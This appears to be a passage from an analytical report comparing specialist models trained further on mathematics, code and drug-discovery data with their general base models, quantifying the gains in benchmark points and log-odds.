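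More examples of the same kind may not be enough to separate the models again. In another of Li and Wagle's experiments, training on 3,000 examples, about half of them on intentions, raised the 4B model's Banking77 score from 69.0% to 74.6%. Training on the full set of 95,461 raised it only to 76.7%, and brought the small model to 64.0%. Most of the 4B model's gain therefore came from the first 3% of the examples. Training on the full set also made the 4B model answer "yes" too often, and its JevBench score fell to 74.9%.

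Fine-tuning a strong base requires data that contain something the model hasn't already learned, and such data are harder to collect. If small and large models perform equally well after training on the same dataset, the larger model has little headroom on that dataset, but it could still have a lot with better examples.

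## Mathematics: continued pretraining from Minerva to the present

Developers have been training general models further on mathematical text since at least 2022, and most report results on the same test, MATH. Mathematics therefore has a longer run of paired comparisons than finance, medicine or law. MATH contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks the final answer. The answers are numbers or formulas, so guesses are almost never right and log-odds need no correction for guessing.

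### Minerva at three sizes

Google made Minerva by continuing the pretraining of PaLM, the general model behind Med-PaLM. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes a corpus of 38.5 billion tokens, 21 billion from scientific papers and 17.5 billion from web pages containing formulas. The researchers removed most of each page's formatting code but kept the equations. PaLM's pretraining had included neither set, whereas the base models in the medical studies had probably already trained on many of the medical papers.

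| Size | Extra training (billion tokens) | PaLM on MATH (%) | Minerva on MATH (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 164 | 1.5 | 14.1 | +12.6 | +2.38 |
| 62B | 109 | 4.4 | 27.6 | +23.2 | +2.11 |
| 540B | 26 | 8.8 | 33.6 | +24.8 | +1.66 |

The larger base models gained about twice as many points as the smallest one. The share of errors removed also rose with size, from 13% to 27%. But the gain measured in log-odds fell with each increase in size.

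The decline in log-odds gains is only weakly supported. The smallest model went through the mathematical text about four times, while the largest got through less than two thirds of it. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model highly undertrained, and it would probably have gained more if trained on as many tokens as the others. Its run still used about ten times as much compute as the smallest model's, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. Log-odds are also very sensitive to small changes at scores as low as PaLM 8B's 1.5%, or about 75 problems out of 5,000. If a better prompt had raised that score to 3%, the smallest model's gain would have been 1.67, the same as the largest model's.

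A base model with a great deal of headroom on one mathematics test can have almost none on another. On GSM8K, the set of simpler word problems, Minerva gained 12.1 points over PaLM at 8 billion parameters, 19.4 at 62 billion and only 2.3 at 540 billion, where PaLM already scored 56.5%. In log-odds, the largest model gained 0.09 on GSM8K and 1.66 on MATH from the same training. GSM8K's problems are in everyday language and need only basic arithmetic, so a large general model had presumably learned most of what they require. MATH's competition problems are full of notation that was rare in PaLM's pretraining data.

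Minerva's best score on MATH was 50.3%, which its largest model reached by generating 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't report a PaLM score on MATH using this method, so only the two models' single-answer results can be compared fairly.

### Llemma and the effect of a calculator

Google never released Minerva. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built an open equivalent from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on program code. They trained it on a 55-billion-token corpus of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. Accuracy on MATH rose from 4.5% to 18.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 12.2% to 25.0% for the 34-billion-parameter model.

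The smaller model trained on 200 billion tokens and the larger on 50 billion, so they used roughly equal compute. With that budget, the larger base gained slightly less in points (12.8 against 13.5) and much less in log-odds (0.88 against 1.54). The pattern might differ with more compute, because the larger model hadn't completed one pass through the corpus.

Most of Llemma's advantage over Code Llama disappeared when both models could use Python. Azerbayev and colleagues also had each model write a program to help solve each problem, then ran the program. Code Llama scored 17.2% at the smaller size and 23.5% at the larger, while Llemma scored 21.5% and 27.1%. Llemma's lead was about 4 points at both sizes, less than a third of its lead without Python. Code Llama 34B with Python came close to Llemma 34B without it. Continued pretraining seems to have taught the models a good deal of calculation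 that a base model could have done with Python instead.

Some test problems also appeared in the training text. Azerbayev and colleagues found that about 7% of MATH's test problems shared a run of 30 words with it. They read 100 of the matching web pages, and half gave the correct answer. But Llemma 34B did no better on the problems with matches. On the hardest level, it solved 6.1% of those and 6.4% of the rest. Memorised answers therefore explain little of the gain, although the check would have missed reworded copies.

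### How DeepSeekMath selected its corpus

The Chinese company DeepSeek suspected that the public web held far more useful mathematics than anyone had collected. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an iterative method for finding it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

They first trained a small classifier on 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath, an existing collection of mathematical pages, and 500,000 random pages from the archive, teaching it to tell the two sets apart. They then used it to score the archive's 40 billion distinct pages and kept the highest-scoring ones.

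The first round missed many good pages because the training examples were too similar. To find more varied ones, Shao and colleagues grouped the archive by website. If the classifier had chosen more than 10% of a site's pages, they treated the site as mathematical and marked by hand which of its sections contained mathematics. They then added the pages the classifier had missed in those sections to the training examples and trained a better classifier on the larger set.

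They stopped after four rounds, because they had already found almost 98% of the fourth round's pages in the third. They kept 35.5 million pages, fewer than one in a thousand, containing 120 billion tokens. To keep test problems out, they deleted any passage that shared a run of ten words with a benchmark.

DeepSeekMath 7B started from a code model, DeepSeek-Coder-Base-v1.5, and trained on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from this corpus. This raised its MATH score from 12.5% to 36.2%, a gain of 23.7 points, or 1.38 in log-odds. The resulting model also beat the largest Minerva, which has 77 times as many parameters. Supervised training on worked solutions then raised the score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.7%. The full recipe added about 39 points, a little over half of them from continued pretraining.

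### What the corpus and the code contribute

Whether a base model appears to have any headroom can depend on the text used for further training. Shao and colleagues took a general model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 3.0% on MATH, and trained a separate copy on each of four corpora for 150 billion tokens. The copy trained on MathPile, which is mostly scientific papers, reached only 3.3%. The others reached 8.9% with OpenWebMath, 11.2% with Llemma's corpus and 13.6% with DeepSeek's own. Repetition put the smaller corpora at a disadvantage, since 150 billion tokens is about 17 passes through MathPile. But DeepSeek's corpus was already ahead of Llemma's after 50 billion tokens, which is only one pass through Llemma's.

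Training on scientific papers worked no better with a stronger base model. Shao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter code model on two collections made up mainly or entirely of papers, and its MATH score fell from 12.5% to 11.5% with one and 11.1% with the other. This may be because papers tend to skip the routine steps that competition problems require, while textbooks and question-and-answer sites spell them out. Similarly, the medical models trained on journal articles got no better at reading clinical notes. Shao and colleagues caution that papers might still help a larger model, or help when combined with other text.

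DeepSeek chose a code model as the base because its researchers believed that code improves mathematical reasoning. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by training one copy on 400 billion tokens of code and another on 400 billion tokens of general text, then training both on the same mathematics. The copy trained on code scored 15.3% on MATH and the other 14.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the models could write Python, the scores were 9.4% and 6.7%. The benefit was clearest on problems a program could solve, and it came from the code training alone, since that copy had already scored 10.0% with Python before it trained on any extra mathematics.

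Narrow training can also make a model worse at other things. In the same experiment, the copy trained on code solved 40% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but only 17% after it was then trained on mathematics. When Shao and colleagues instead mixed the code and mathematics in one round of training, the model solved 39%. It scored about three points lower on MATH without Python than the model trained on code and then mathematics, and they think it may have been too small to absorb both at once.

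The full-size DeepSeekMath, whose training mixture included code and general text, lost very little. It scored 52.6% on MBPP, the same as the code-model checkpoint it started from. The finished code model scored 60.4%, but it had gone through a final stage of training that the checkpoint had not. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, DeepSeekMath scored 54.9%, higher than both versions of the code model. A base specialised in code probably had more general knowledge to recover than a general model would. These tests don't measure how well the model holds a conversation or follows instructions.

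### Two generations of Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team has applied similar recipes to two generations of general models. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained the Qwen2 models on 700 billion tokens of mathematics. The corpus included web pages, books, exam questions and problems that a general Qwen2 model had written. They fine-tuned the resulting Qwen2-Math models to solve problems and used the largest to write more training text. They added this text and more web pages to the corpus, which grew to over a trillion tokens, and trained the newer Qwen2.5 models on it. The base scores for Qwen2.5 come from the team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

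| Base model | Base on MATH (%) | After continued pretraining (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 21.7 | 44.4 | +22.7 | +1.06 |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.2 | 50.4 | +6.2 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2 72B | 51.1 | 60.5 | +9.4 | +0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.0 | 49.8 | +14.8 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8 | 55.4 | +5.6 | +0.22 |

The smallest Qwen2 model gained by far the most, but the largest gained more than the middle one, so gains didn't fall steadily with size. The Qwen2 scores are for the finished general models, although Yang and colleagues started the mathematical training from slightly earlier versions.

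The comparison between generations is more informative because it holds the developer and model size constant. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gain fell from 22.7 points to 14.8, and at 7 billion it fell slightly, from 6.2 to 5.6. The gain also fell at both sizes when measured in log-odds. It fell even though the second corpus was larger and, according to Yang and colleagues, better. The specialists improved by about 5 points at both sizes, but their base models improved by more. The general Qwen2.5 7B scored 49.8%, almost matching the 50.4% of the previous generation's specialist of the same size.

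The headroom shrank because the Qwen team had already put the specialist models' data into its general model. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, general pretraining included training data from Qwen2.5-Math, as well as data that the Qwen2-Math models helped write and filter. The team also used worked solutions from Qwen2.5-Math when it trained the general models to follow instructions. In terms of the earlier count, this raises the overlap between what the base model can already do and what the mathematical data can teach it.

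Qwen2.5 7B still gained 5.6 points from a corpus that overlapped with its own pretraining data. Specialised training gives that material far more weight than Qwen2.5's general pretraining could, because the latter covered 18 trillion tokens on every subject. The previous generation was trained on only 7 trillion tokens, so the extra mathematics can't account for all of the base model's improvement. Isolating the effect of the mathematics would require a version of Qwen2.5 pretrained without the specialised models' data.

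Across all the pairs so far, the log-odds gain falls fairly regularly as the base score rises. It was 1.5 or more for every base that started below 10%, between 0.6 and 1.4 for those between 12% and 35%, and below 0.4 for those above 44%. The gain in percentage points shows no such pattern. PaLM 540B, DeepSeek's code model and Qwen2 1.5B all gained between 22 and 25 points, from bases that scored 9%, 12.5% and 22%. The log-odds trend is the best evidence for shrinking headroom in this field, but the later bases had also already been trained on more mathematics. The trend fits the idea that general pretraining uses up the headroom at least as well as it fits the idea that strong models learn less from new material.

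Continued pretraining is also only the first stage of training. Yang and colleagues next trained their specialist models on worked solutions and with reinforcement learning, and compared them with the general Qwen2 chat models.

| Size | General Qwen2 chat model (%) | Qwen2-Math chat model (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25.1 | 69.4 | +44.3 | +1.91 |
| 7B | 52.9 | 75.1 | +22.2 | +0.99 |
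| 72B | 69.0 | 84.0 | +15.0 | +0.86 |

At 7 billion parameters, the specialist led by 22 points at this stage, although continued pretraining had added only 6. The general models' instruction training was less focused on mathematics, which would account for part of the difference. The mathematical corpus may also have prepared the specialists to learn more from the worked solutions. A developer who measured headroom with continued pretraining alone would have badly underestimated it. The gain is smaller for larger models in both points and log-odds, but the 72-billion-parameter specialist still made almost 50% fewer errors than the general model.

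In September 2024, the best of these specialists, Qwen2.5-Math 72B, scored 85.9% on MATH after its full training, against 81.1% for GPT-4o, a leading general model. With Python and a second model to pick the best of eight solutions, it scored 92.9%. That leaves too little room on MATH to show how much a stronger base model would gain. To measure that gain, developers who build specialists on today's best general models need to use harder problems and publish the base model's score on them.

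### Testing the gains with brief reinforcement learning

Many teams have since fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, usually with reinforcement learning, and reported large improvements. Wang and Heckel tested some of the resulting models, and the models' 27-point average lead over their base almost vanished in the experiment. The base had already trained on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics, so the experiment casts doubt on what the later fine-tuning added but does not test the gain from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Math.

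In the first stage of that experiment, each model wrote 32 solutions to the one labelled problem, and training reinforced the right ones. One problem can't teach much mathematics, but it can teach the model to finish its reasoning and put the answer where the scoring program reads it. Because wrong answers are scattered, the majority vote in the second stage works when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

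The vote can reward wrong answers if the model hasn't yet learned the task. Wang and Heckel tried the second stage alone with a general 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a test of diagnosis from hospital records. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases. Its solutions then agreed almost perfectly, so it kept earning the reward, but its accuracy was 25%. Starting with a few labelled cases prevented this.

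Training on the test questions might have given the base model an unfair advantage. To check, Wang and Heckel split MATH500, a 500-problem version of MATH, into two halves, trained several models on one half and tested them on both. Scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower, so what the models had learned carried over to new problems of the same kind.

An untuned model's score can be very misleading. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had trained on mathematical problems, yet its reported score on MATH500 was 0.6%, while a version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After the brief training, the base model scored 40.5% and the tuned version 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49 points to about 6. Some of this change comes from different test conditions, since the earlier scores are from other researchers' papers and Wang and Heckel ran the later tests themselves,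 which is presumably why the tuned version's score fell.

The versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's output probably kept their lead because voting can only strengthen answers the base already produces fairly often, while a stronger teacher's solutions can contain methods the base would rarely or never find. Wang and Heckel may have understated the advantage, because they cut off solutions at about 3,000 tokens and models trained on R1's output tend to reason for much longer.

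The results of this kind of training depend heavily on the choice of examples. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public collections, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Most of the 27 points still count as headroom, but gaining them took very little compute. In a trial on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two stages took under two hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The benefit of using more compute than this is uncertain, and it was small for most of the reinforcement learning recipes in the study.

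Answer formatting could also have inflated the earlier gains from continued pretraining. The MATH prompt gave Minerva, Llemma and their base models four worked examples of how to present an answer, but such examples aren't always enough. On 32 questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, Llemma 7B scored 53.1% and its base model, Code Llama 7B, scored 9.4%. Code Llama's score was well below chance, largely because it often failed to end with a valid answer, so the gap overstates how much mathematics Llemma learned from continued pretraining.

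Formal proofs offer a partial check, because a proof assistant (software that verifies every logical step) accepts or rejects the whole argument. Azerbayev and colleagues tested models on about 240 theorems in two proof assistants. Llemma 7B proved 22.1% in one and 26.2% in the other, compared with 17.6% and 20.5% for Code Llama. The larger Llemma gained a little under 4 points in each. Llemma did better in every comparison, but by only 8 to 14 proofs. Its training corpus also included over a billion tokens of formal mathematics, so some of the improvement may be fluency in the proof assistants' languages.

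## Code: specialist models built on successive bases

Developers have also trained general models further on code, and these comparisons cover 2023 to 2026. The tests run the model's program and check the results, so guessing would score close to zero, as on MATH. HumanEval, the most widely used early test, has 164 problems. Each gives the name and description of a short Python function, and the model writes the code.

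### Code Llama at four sizes

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta turned Llama 2 into a family of code models. Meta trained the three smaller sizes on a further 500 billion tokens and, some months later, the largest on a trillion. About 85% of the tokens were code, and most of the rest came from discussions of code and ordinary text.

| Test | Size | Llama 2 (%) | Code Llama (%) | Points | Log-odds |
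|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7B | 12.2 | 33.5 | +21.3 | +1.29 |
| HumanEval | 13B | 20.1 | 36.0 | +15.9 | +0.80 |
| HumanEval | 34B | 22.6 | 48.8 | +26.2 | +1.18 |
| HumanEval | 70B | 30.5 | 53.0 | +22.5 | +0.94 |
| MBPP | 7B | 20.8 | 41.4 | +20.6 | +0.99 |
| MBPP | 13B | 27.6 | 47.0 | +19.4 | +0.84 |
| MBPP | 34B | 33.8 | 55.0 | +21.2 | +0.87 |
| MBPP | 70B | 45.4 | 62.4 | +17.0 | +0.69 |

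The gain in points hardly depends on model size. Measured in log-odds, the gain is smaller for the largest model than for the smallest on both tests, while the share of errors removed rises from about a quarter to just under a third. The dip at 13 billion parameters on HumanEval may well be due to chance, since each problem counts for 0.6 points and the dip doesn't recur on MBPP, a larger test. The 34-billion-parameter model's training also differed slightly, because Meta trained only the other three to fill in gaps in the middle of a program as well as to continue one.

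Meta trained the largest model on twice as many tokens as the smaller ones, so its gain would probably have been smaller with an equal token budget. It is hard to say how much smaller, because the extra training was mostly repetition. Every size used the same data, and the smaller models' training already included about two passes through the code, so the largest model's must have included about four.

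A compute-equivalent gain is easy to estimate for the smallest model. Malaquias Junior and colleagues point out that Code Llama 7B matched Llama 2 70B, which is roughly right, since it scored 3 points higher on HumanEval and 4 points lower on MBPP. Llama 2 70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B and was also pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, so code training was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute while using 25% more. The same estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model would require a larger Llama 2, which doesn't exist.

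Much of the larger models' gain was in reliability. Rozière and colleagues also measured the share of problems each model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. On HumanEval, this share rose from 44.4% for Llama 2 7B to 85.9% for Code Llama 7B, but only from 87.0% for Llama 2 70B to 96.2% for Code Llama 70B. The larger base could write a correct program for most of the problems but usually failed on the first try. Someone able to check programs automatically could therefore have got much of the benefit by running the untuned Llama 2 70B many times, though this would have used more compute per problem.

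Even after 500 billion tokens, code training on another 100 billion, three quarters of them Python, raised HumanEval scores by a further 4 to 7 points at every model size.

### DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and its general sibling

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) received far more additional training. It started from a checkpoint of the general model DeepSeek-V2 that had trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, and was trained on 6 trillion more, of which 60% were code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary text. The larger of its two versions has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them for each token.

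The closest available comparison is with the finished DeepSeek-V2, which continued training on general text from around the same point until it had seen 8.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports a HumanEval score of 81.1% for the chat version of this model. The chat version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 90.2%, which is 9.1 points higher (0.76 in log-odds) and cuts the error rate almost in half.

Both models were trained from the same 4.2-trillion-token checkpoint, so the difference shows what specialising added over further general training. The code model's gain over that checkpoint was presumably larger, since the general model also had time to improve. The code model was also trained on about 2 trillion more tokens in total. The two scores come from separate documents, and small differences in prompts could account for some of the nine points.

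Other pairs of published scores for these models would be misleading. On LiveCodeBench, which collects recent programming-contest problems, the general model scored 32.5% and the code model 43.4%, but on problems from different months. Alibaba's Qwen team tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2 before its chat training and reported 50.0% on HumanEval. Comparing that with the general chat model's 81.1% would wrongly suggest that training on 6 trillion tokens of mostly code and mathematics had made the model much worse at programming. The chat version of the code model scored 40 points higher than the version Qwen tested because of chat training and a different prompt.

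The model lost some factual knowledge through specialising. It scored 82.3% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek-V2. But it did better on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 83.9% to DeepSeek-V2's 79.7%.

### Qwen2.5-Coder at six sizes

In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on another 5.5 trillion tokens. They report the code models' scores at six sizes, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the matching scores for the general models. The table uses MultiPL-E, which has HumanEval-style problems in eight programming languages and so gives steadier results than HumanEval itself.

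| Size | Qwen2.5 (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder (%) | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.9 | 24.7 | +5.8 | +0.34 |
| 1.5B | 33.1 | 41.1 | +8.0 | +0.34 |
| 3B | 41.2 | 48.0 | +6.8 | +0.28 |
| 7B | 50.3 | 57.5 | +7.2 | +0.29 |
| 14B | 53.5 | 59.9 | +6.4 | +0.26 |
| 32B | 59.4 | 63.9 | +4.5 | +0.19 |

Every size received the same number of tokens, and the gain in log-odds falls slowly as the base gets larger. Results on the Python tests are less regular. On HumanEval, the change ranges from a loss of 2.5 points at the smallest size to a gain of 10.3 at 3 billion parameters, and the largest model gained 7.4. On MBPP, the largest model lost 1.5 points, but its base already scored 84.5%.

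These gains probably understate what code training can add to a model of this strength, because the Qwen team had already put the code model's training data into Qwen2.5's general pretraining, as it did with the mathematics data. Hui and colleagues also gave up a little coding ability to keep the model useful for other things. In a 7-billion-parameter trial, training only on code gave an average of 49.8 on common coding tests and 40.3 on BigCodeBench, a harder set. A mixture of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics gave 48.3 and 38.3. The team chose the mixture, which scored 62.9 on MMLU, against 42.8 for pure code. An organisation that cared only about code might have gained another point or two by training on code alone.

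General models overtook older specialists in code too. The general Qwen2.5 7B scored 57.9% on HumanEval in 2024, almost 5 points more than Code Llama 70B, which has ten times as many parameters. Code training still improved Qwen2.5 7B by 3.7 points on HumanEval and 7.2 on MultiPL-E.

### The growth of the training budget

| Specialist | Further tokens (trillions) | Base's earlier pretraining (trillions) | Further tokens as a share |
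|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B to 34B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Code Llama 70B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 143% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.5 | 18.0 | 31% |

The code models of 2024 received about eleven times as many tokens of further training as most of the Code Llama family. At six operations per parameter per token, the code training took about 1.0 × 10²³ operations for Code Llama 34B and about 1.1 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The Qwen figure is more than four times the compute that Bloomberg used to train BloombergGPT from scratch. If a specialist's lead over its base had stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, achieving that lead would therefore have taken much more training in 2024.

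The specialists' lead over their base models shrank despite the larger token budget. At 7 billion parameters, code training raised log-odds on HumanEval by 1.29 for Llama 2 and by 0.15 for Qwen2.5, which received eleven times as many tokens in that training. At 32 to 34 billion, the gain fell from 1.18 to 0.32. Qwen2.5 would probably have gained even less from Meta's budget of 500 billion tokens, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

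The extra tokens may have added little, however. Zhu and colleagues trained small models from scratch to test their corpus. Doubling the training from 1 to 2 trillion tokens raised a billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 36.0% to 37.2% and its average over eight languages from 31.2% to 32.0%. Its MBPP score rose more, by 5 points. Replacing DeepSeek's previous code corpus with the new one, at the same number of tokens, raised the HumanEval score by 5.5 points. If larger models behave similarly, better data did more than additional tokens to sustain the gains.

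The specialist training budget grew elevenfold in absolute terms, from Code Llama's 500 billion tokens to Qwen2.5-Coder's 5.5 trillion, but only from 25% to 31% as a share of the base model's pretraining. The share is a reasonable measure for a large developer, whose spending on specialist models can grow along with its spending on general ones. The absolute figure is more relevant to a hospital, a university or a criminal group with a fixed sum to spend, and for them the headroom in code shrank more than the published gains suggest.

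DeepSeek's additional training was longer than the training that came before it, so calling it fine-tuning stretches the term. A developer could have used that much compute to train a new model of the same size from scratch. The 0.76 gain in log-odds shows that specialising still helped at a high level of ability, but it is weak evidence of what a modest round of training would have done.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

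The coding models of 2026 work as agents that search and edit files, run commands and correct their own mistakes, often over hundreds of steps. Cursor, which sells a code editor built around such an agent, trained Composer 2 for this work from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Kimi K2.5 was made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which confirmed the use of its model in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

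According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued K2.5's pretraining on text that was mostly code, then added a short stage of supervised training. Next, it ran large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in a copy of the environment its customers use. The reward favoured correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice.

Cursor tested the result on three benchmarks. It built CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions. Terminal-Bench covers a wide range of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in public projects. Brackets show the developers' own figures where they differ from those Cursor used.

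| Test | Kimi K2.5 (%) | Composer 2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 58.0 (65.4) | 66.5 (75.1) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 75.8 (77.8) | 76.8 |

On CursorBench, the gain over the base was 25.3 points, or 1.04 in log-odds. Code Llama gained about as much over Llama 2 on HumanEval, but its base was far weaker and the tasks were much easier. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, while a HumanEval solution is usually a few lines long.

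The gain was smaller on the public tests. On Terminal-Bench it was 14.4 points by Cursor's measurement and 10.9 against Moonshot's own score for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual it was 8.6 points by Cursor's measurement but only 0.7 against Moonshot's. K2.5 evidently did worse with Cursor's tools and short prompt than in Moonshot's set-up, while Composer 2 had been trained with Cursor's tools throughout its reinforcement learning. Part of the CursorBench gain probably comes from this familiarity with the tools. Cursor's customers still benefit from it, but a short round of training with those tools might have produced some of it at much lower cost.

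The 0.7-point difference is too small to mean anything, and benchmarks of this type have other problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a related Python benchmark, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory and that many of the tasks it audited had faulty tests. SWE-bench Multilingual also draws on public code, so models may have seen its answers too.

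Composer 2 was competitive with the general models available in March 2026 but not clearly better. GPT-5.4 beat it on all three tests. GPT-5.4's lead on Terminal-Bench would have been larger if OpenAI's safety filters hadn't blocked five tasks, which Cursor scored as failures. Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 by 3 points on CursorBench and lost to it by 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Its main advantage was price. Cursor reports that it cost much less to run than models of similar accuracy. Cursor trained the model, wrote the private benchmark on which it did best and ran most of the tests, so outsiders can't check the largest gain.

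To examine how its two main stages of training interact, Cursor also gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by the same supervised and reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards at the end. This suggests that improving the base needn't use up the benefit of later training. However, the experiment compares final rewards, and a copy that finished higher may simply have started higher.

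### More training on the same base

In May 2026, two months after Composer 2, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same K2.5 checkpoint, so any improvement has to come from the further training. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and that scores rose by 11 points on CursorBench, 6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7 on Terminal-Bench. The gains for Composer 2 had therefore understated K2.5's headroom. The 11 points can't be added to the earlier 25, because Cursor had moved to a new version of CursorBench. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the new version, so Composer 2 must have scored about 52% on it, compared with 61.3% on the version used in March.

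The compute used to train base models further for code seems to have grown enormously. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) attributes 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor's own training. If that total includes Moonshot's pretraining, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot had used to make the base, whereas Meta's code training added only a quarter to the compute used for Llama 2 7B. The 85% figure is second-hand, and its wording leaves some doubt about what the total covers. But it fits the trend since 2023, and it means Composer 2.5's score is a poor guide to what someone with little compute could get out of K2.5.

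Some outside evidence suggests that the result holds beyond Cursor's own tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a difficult set of bug-fixing tasks. K2.5 was by then an older open model, so reaching third place probably took a large gain from fine-tuning, though a ranking doesn't measure how large.

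## Biology and chemistry: training on sequences and molecules

The pretraining data of general models includes a great deal of mathematics and code but far less raw biological and chemical data, such as protein sequences, DNA and the structures of drug molecules. These fields can therefore help distinguish between two explanations for shrinking headroom. Further training on sequences and molecules should still add a lot if headroom shrinks because pretraining has already covered the material, but only a little if strong models are simply harder to improve.

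### How sequences and molecules become tokens

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. The longer of human insulin's two chains begins FVNQHLCG. Biologists write DNA with four letters. Chemists often write molecules in SMILES, a notation that puts the atoms and bonds on a single line. Ethanol is CCO and aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close a ring. A language model can process all of these strings as ordinary text.

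The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, tends to split biological sequences badly. Developers usually build it by merging letters that often occur together in everyday text, so a common English word becomes one token. In a protein sequence, the resulting cuts have no biological meaning. One token may cover three amino acids and the next only one, and changing a single letter can shift the cuts around it. The model then has to learn what an amino acid does from the many fragments that contain it. Models built for sequences usually avoid this by giving every amino acid or DNA letter its own token.

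Gene expression, the activity of each gene in a cell, doesn't come as a string at all. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* describes the usual solution, which is to rank a cell's genes by activity and treat them as the words of a sentence. A method called Cell2Sentence writes out the genes' names in that order. This discards the measured levels, but a fitted line recovers them approximately:

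$$x_g \approx a \log r_g + b$$

Here *x_g* is the activity of gene *g*, *r_g* is its rank, and *a* and *b* come from the data. According to *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026), very little information is lost. Gene names also appear in biology papers, so a model trained on text may already encode some information about them. It is much less likely to encode any information about an arbitrary protein fragment.

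### Sequence models without a text base

Some developers skip text and train on sequences from the start. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, has separate tokens for a protein's amino acids, its three-dimensional structure and its function. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and Nvidia, trained on trillions of letters of DNA, one token per letter. Like BloombergGPT, both models were trained from scratch, so their results don't measure a general model's headroom. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on a narrower set of genes could measure Evo 2's headroom, but the result wouldn't apply to language models. Some developers leave hazardous sequences out of the training data, but this limits a model only until someone trains it on those sequences.

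### TxGemma at three sizes

The best paired comparison in this field comes from Google. *TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a family of open general models, on 66 datasets used in drug development. About 7 million records were turned into questions, such as whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain, each with a few sentences of background. Molecules are written as SMILES strings and proteins as strings of amino acids. Models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters each trained on 67 billion tokens, or twelve passes through the data.

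The researchers score 25 of the yes-no tasks by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The first three rows of the table average the published scores on those tasks. The next three show the correlation between predicted and measured values of how strongly drugs bind to proteins, using data from patents. The last three are for retrosynthesis, in which the model predicts which ingredients would react to form a given molecule.

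| Task | Size | Gemma 2 | TxGemma | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 yes-no tasks (AUROC) | 2B | 0.45 | 0.78 | +0.33 |
| 25 yes-no tasks (AUROC) | 9B | 0.57 | 0.78 | +0.21 |
| 25 yes-no tasks (AUROC) | 27B | 0.54 | 0.80 | +0.27 |
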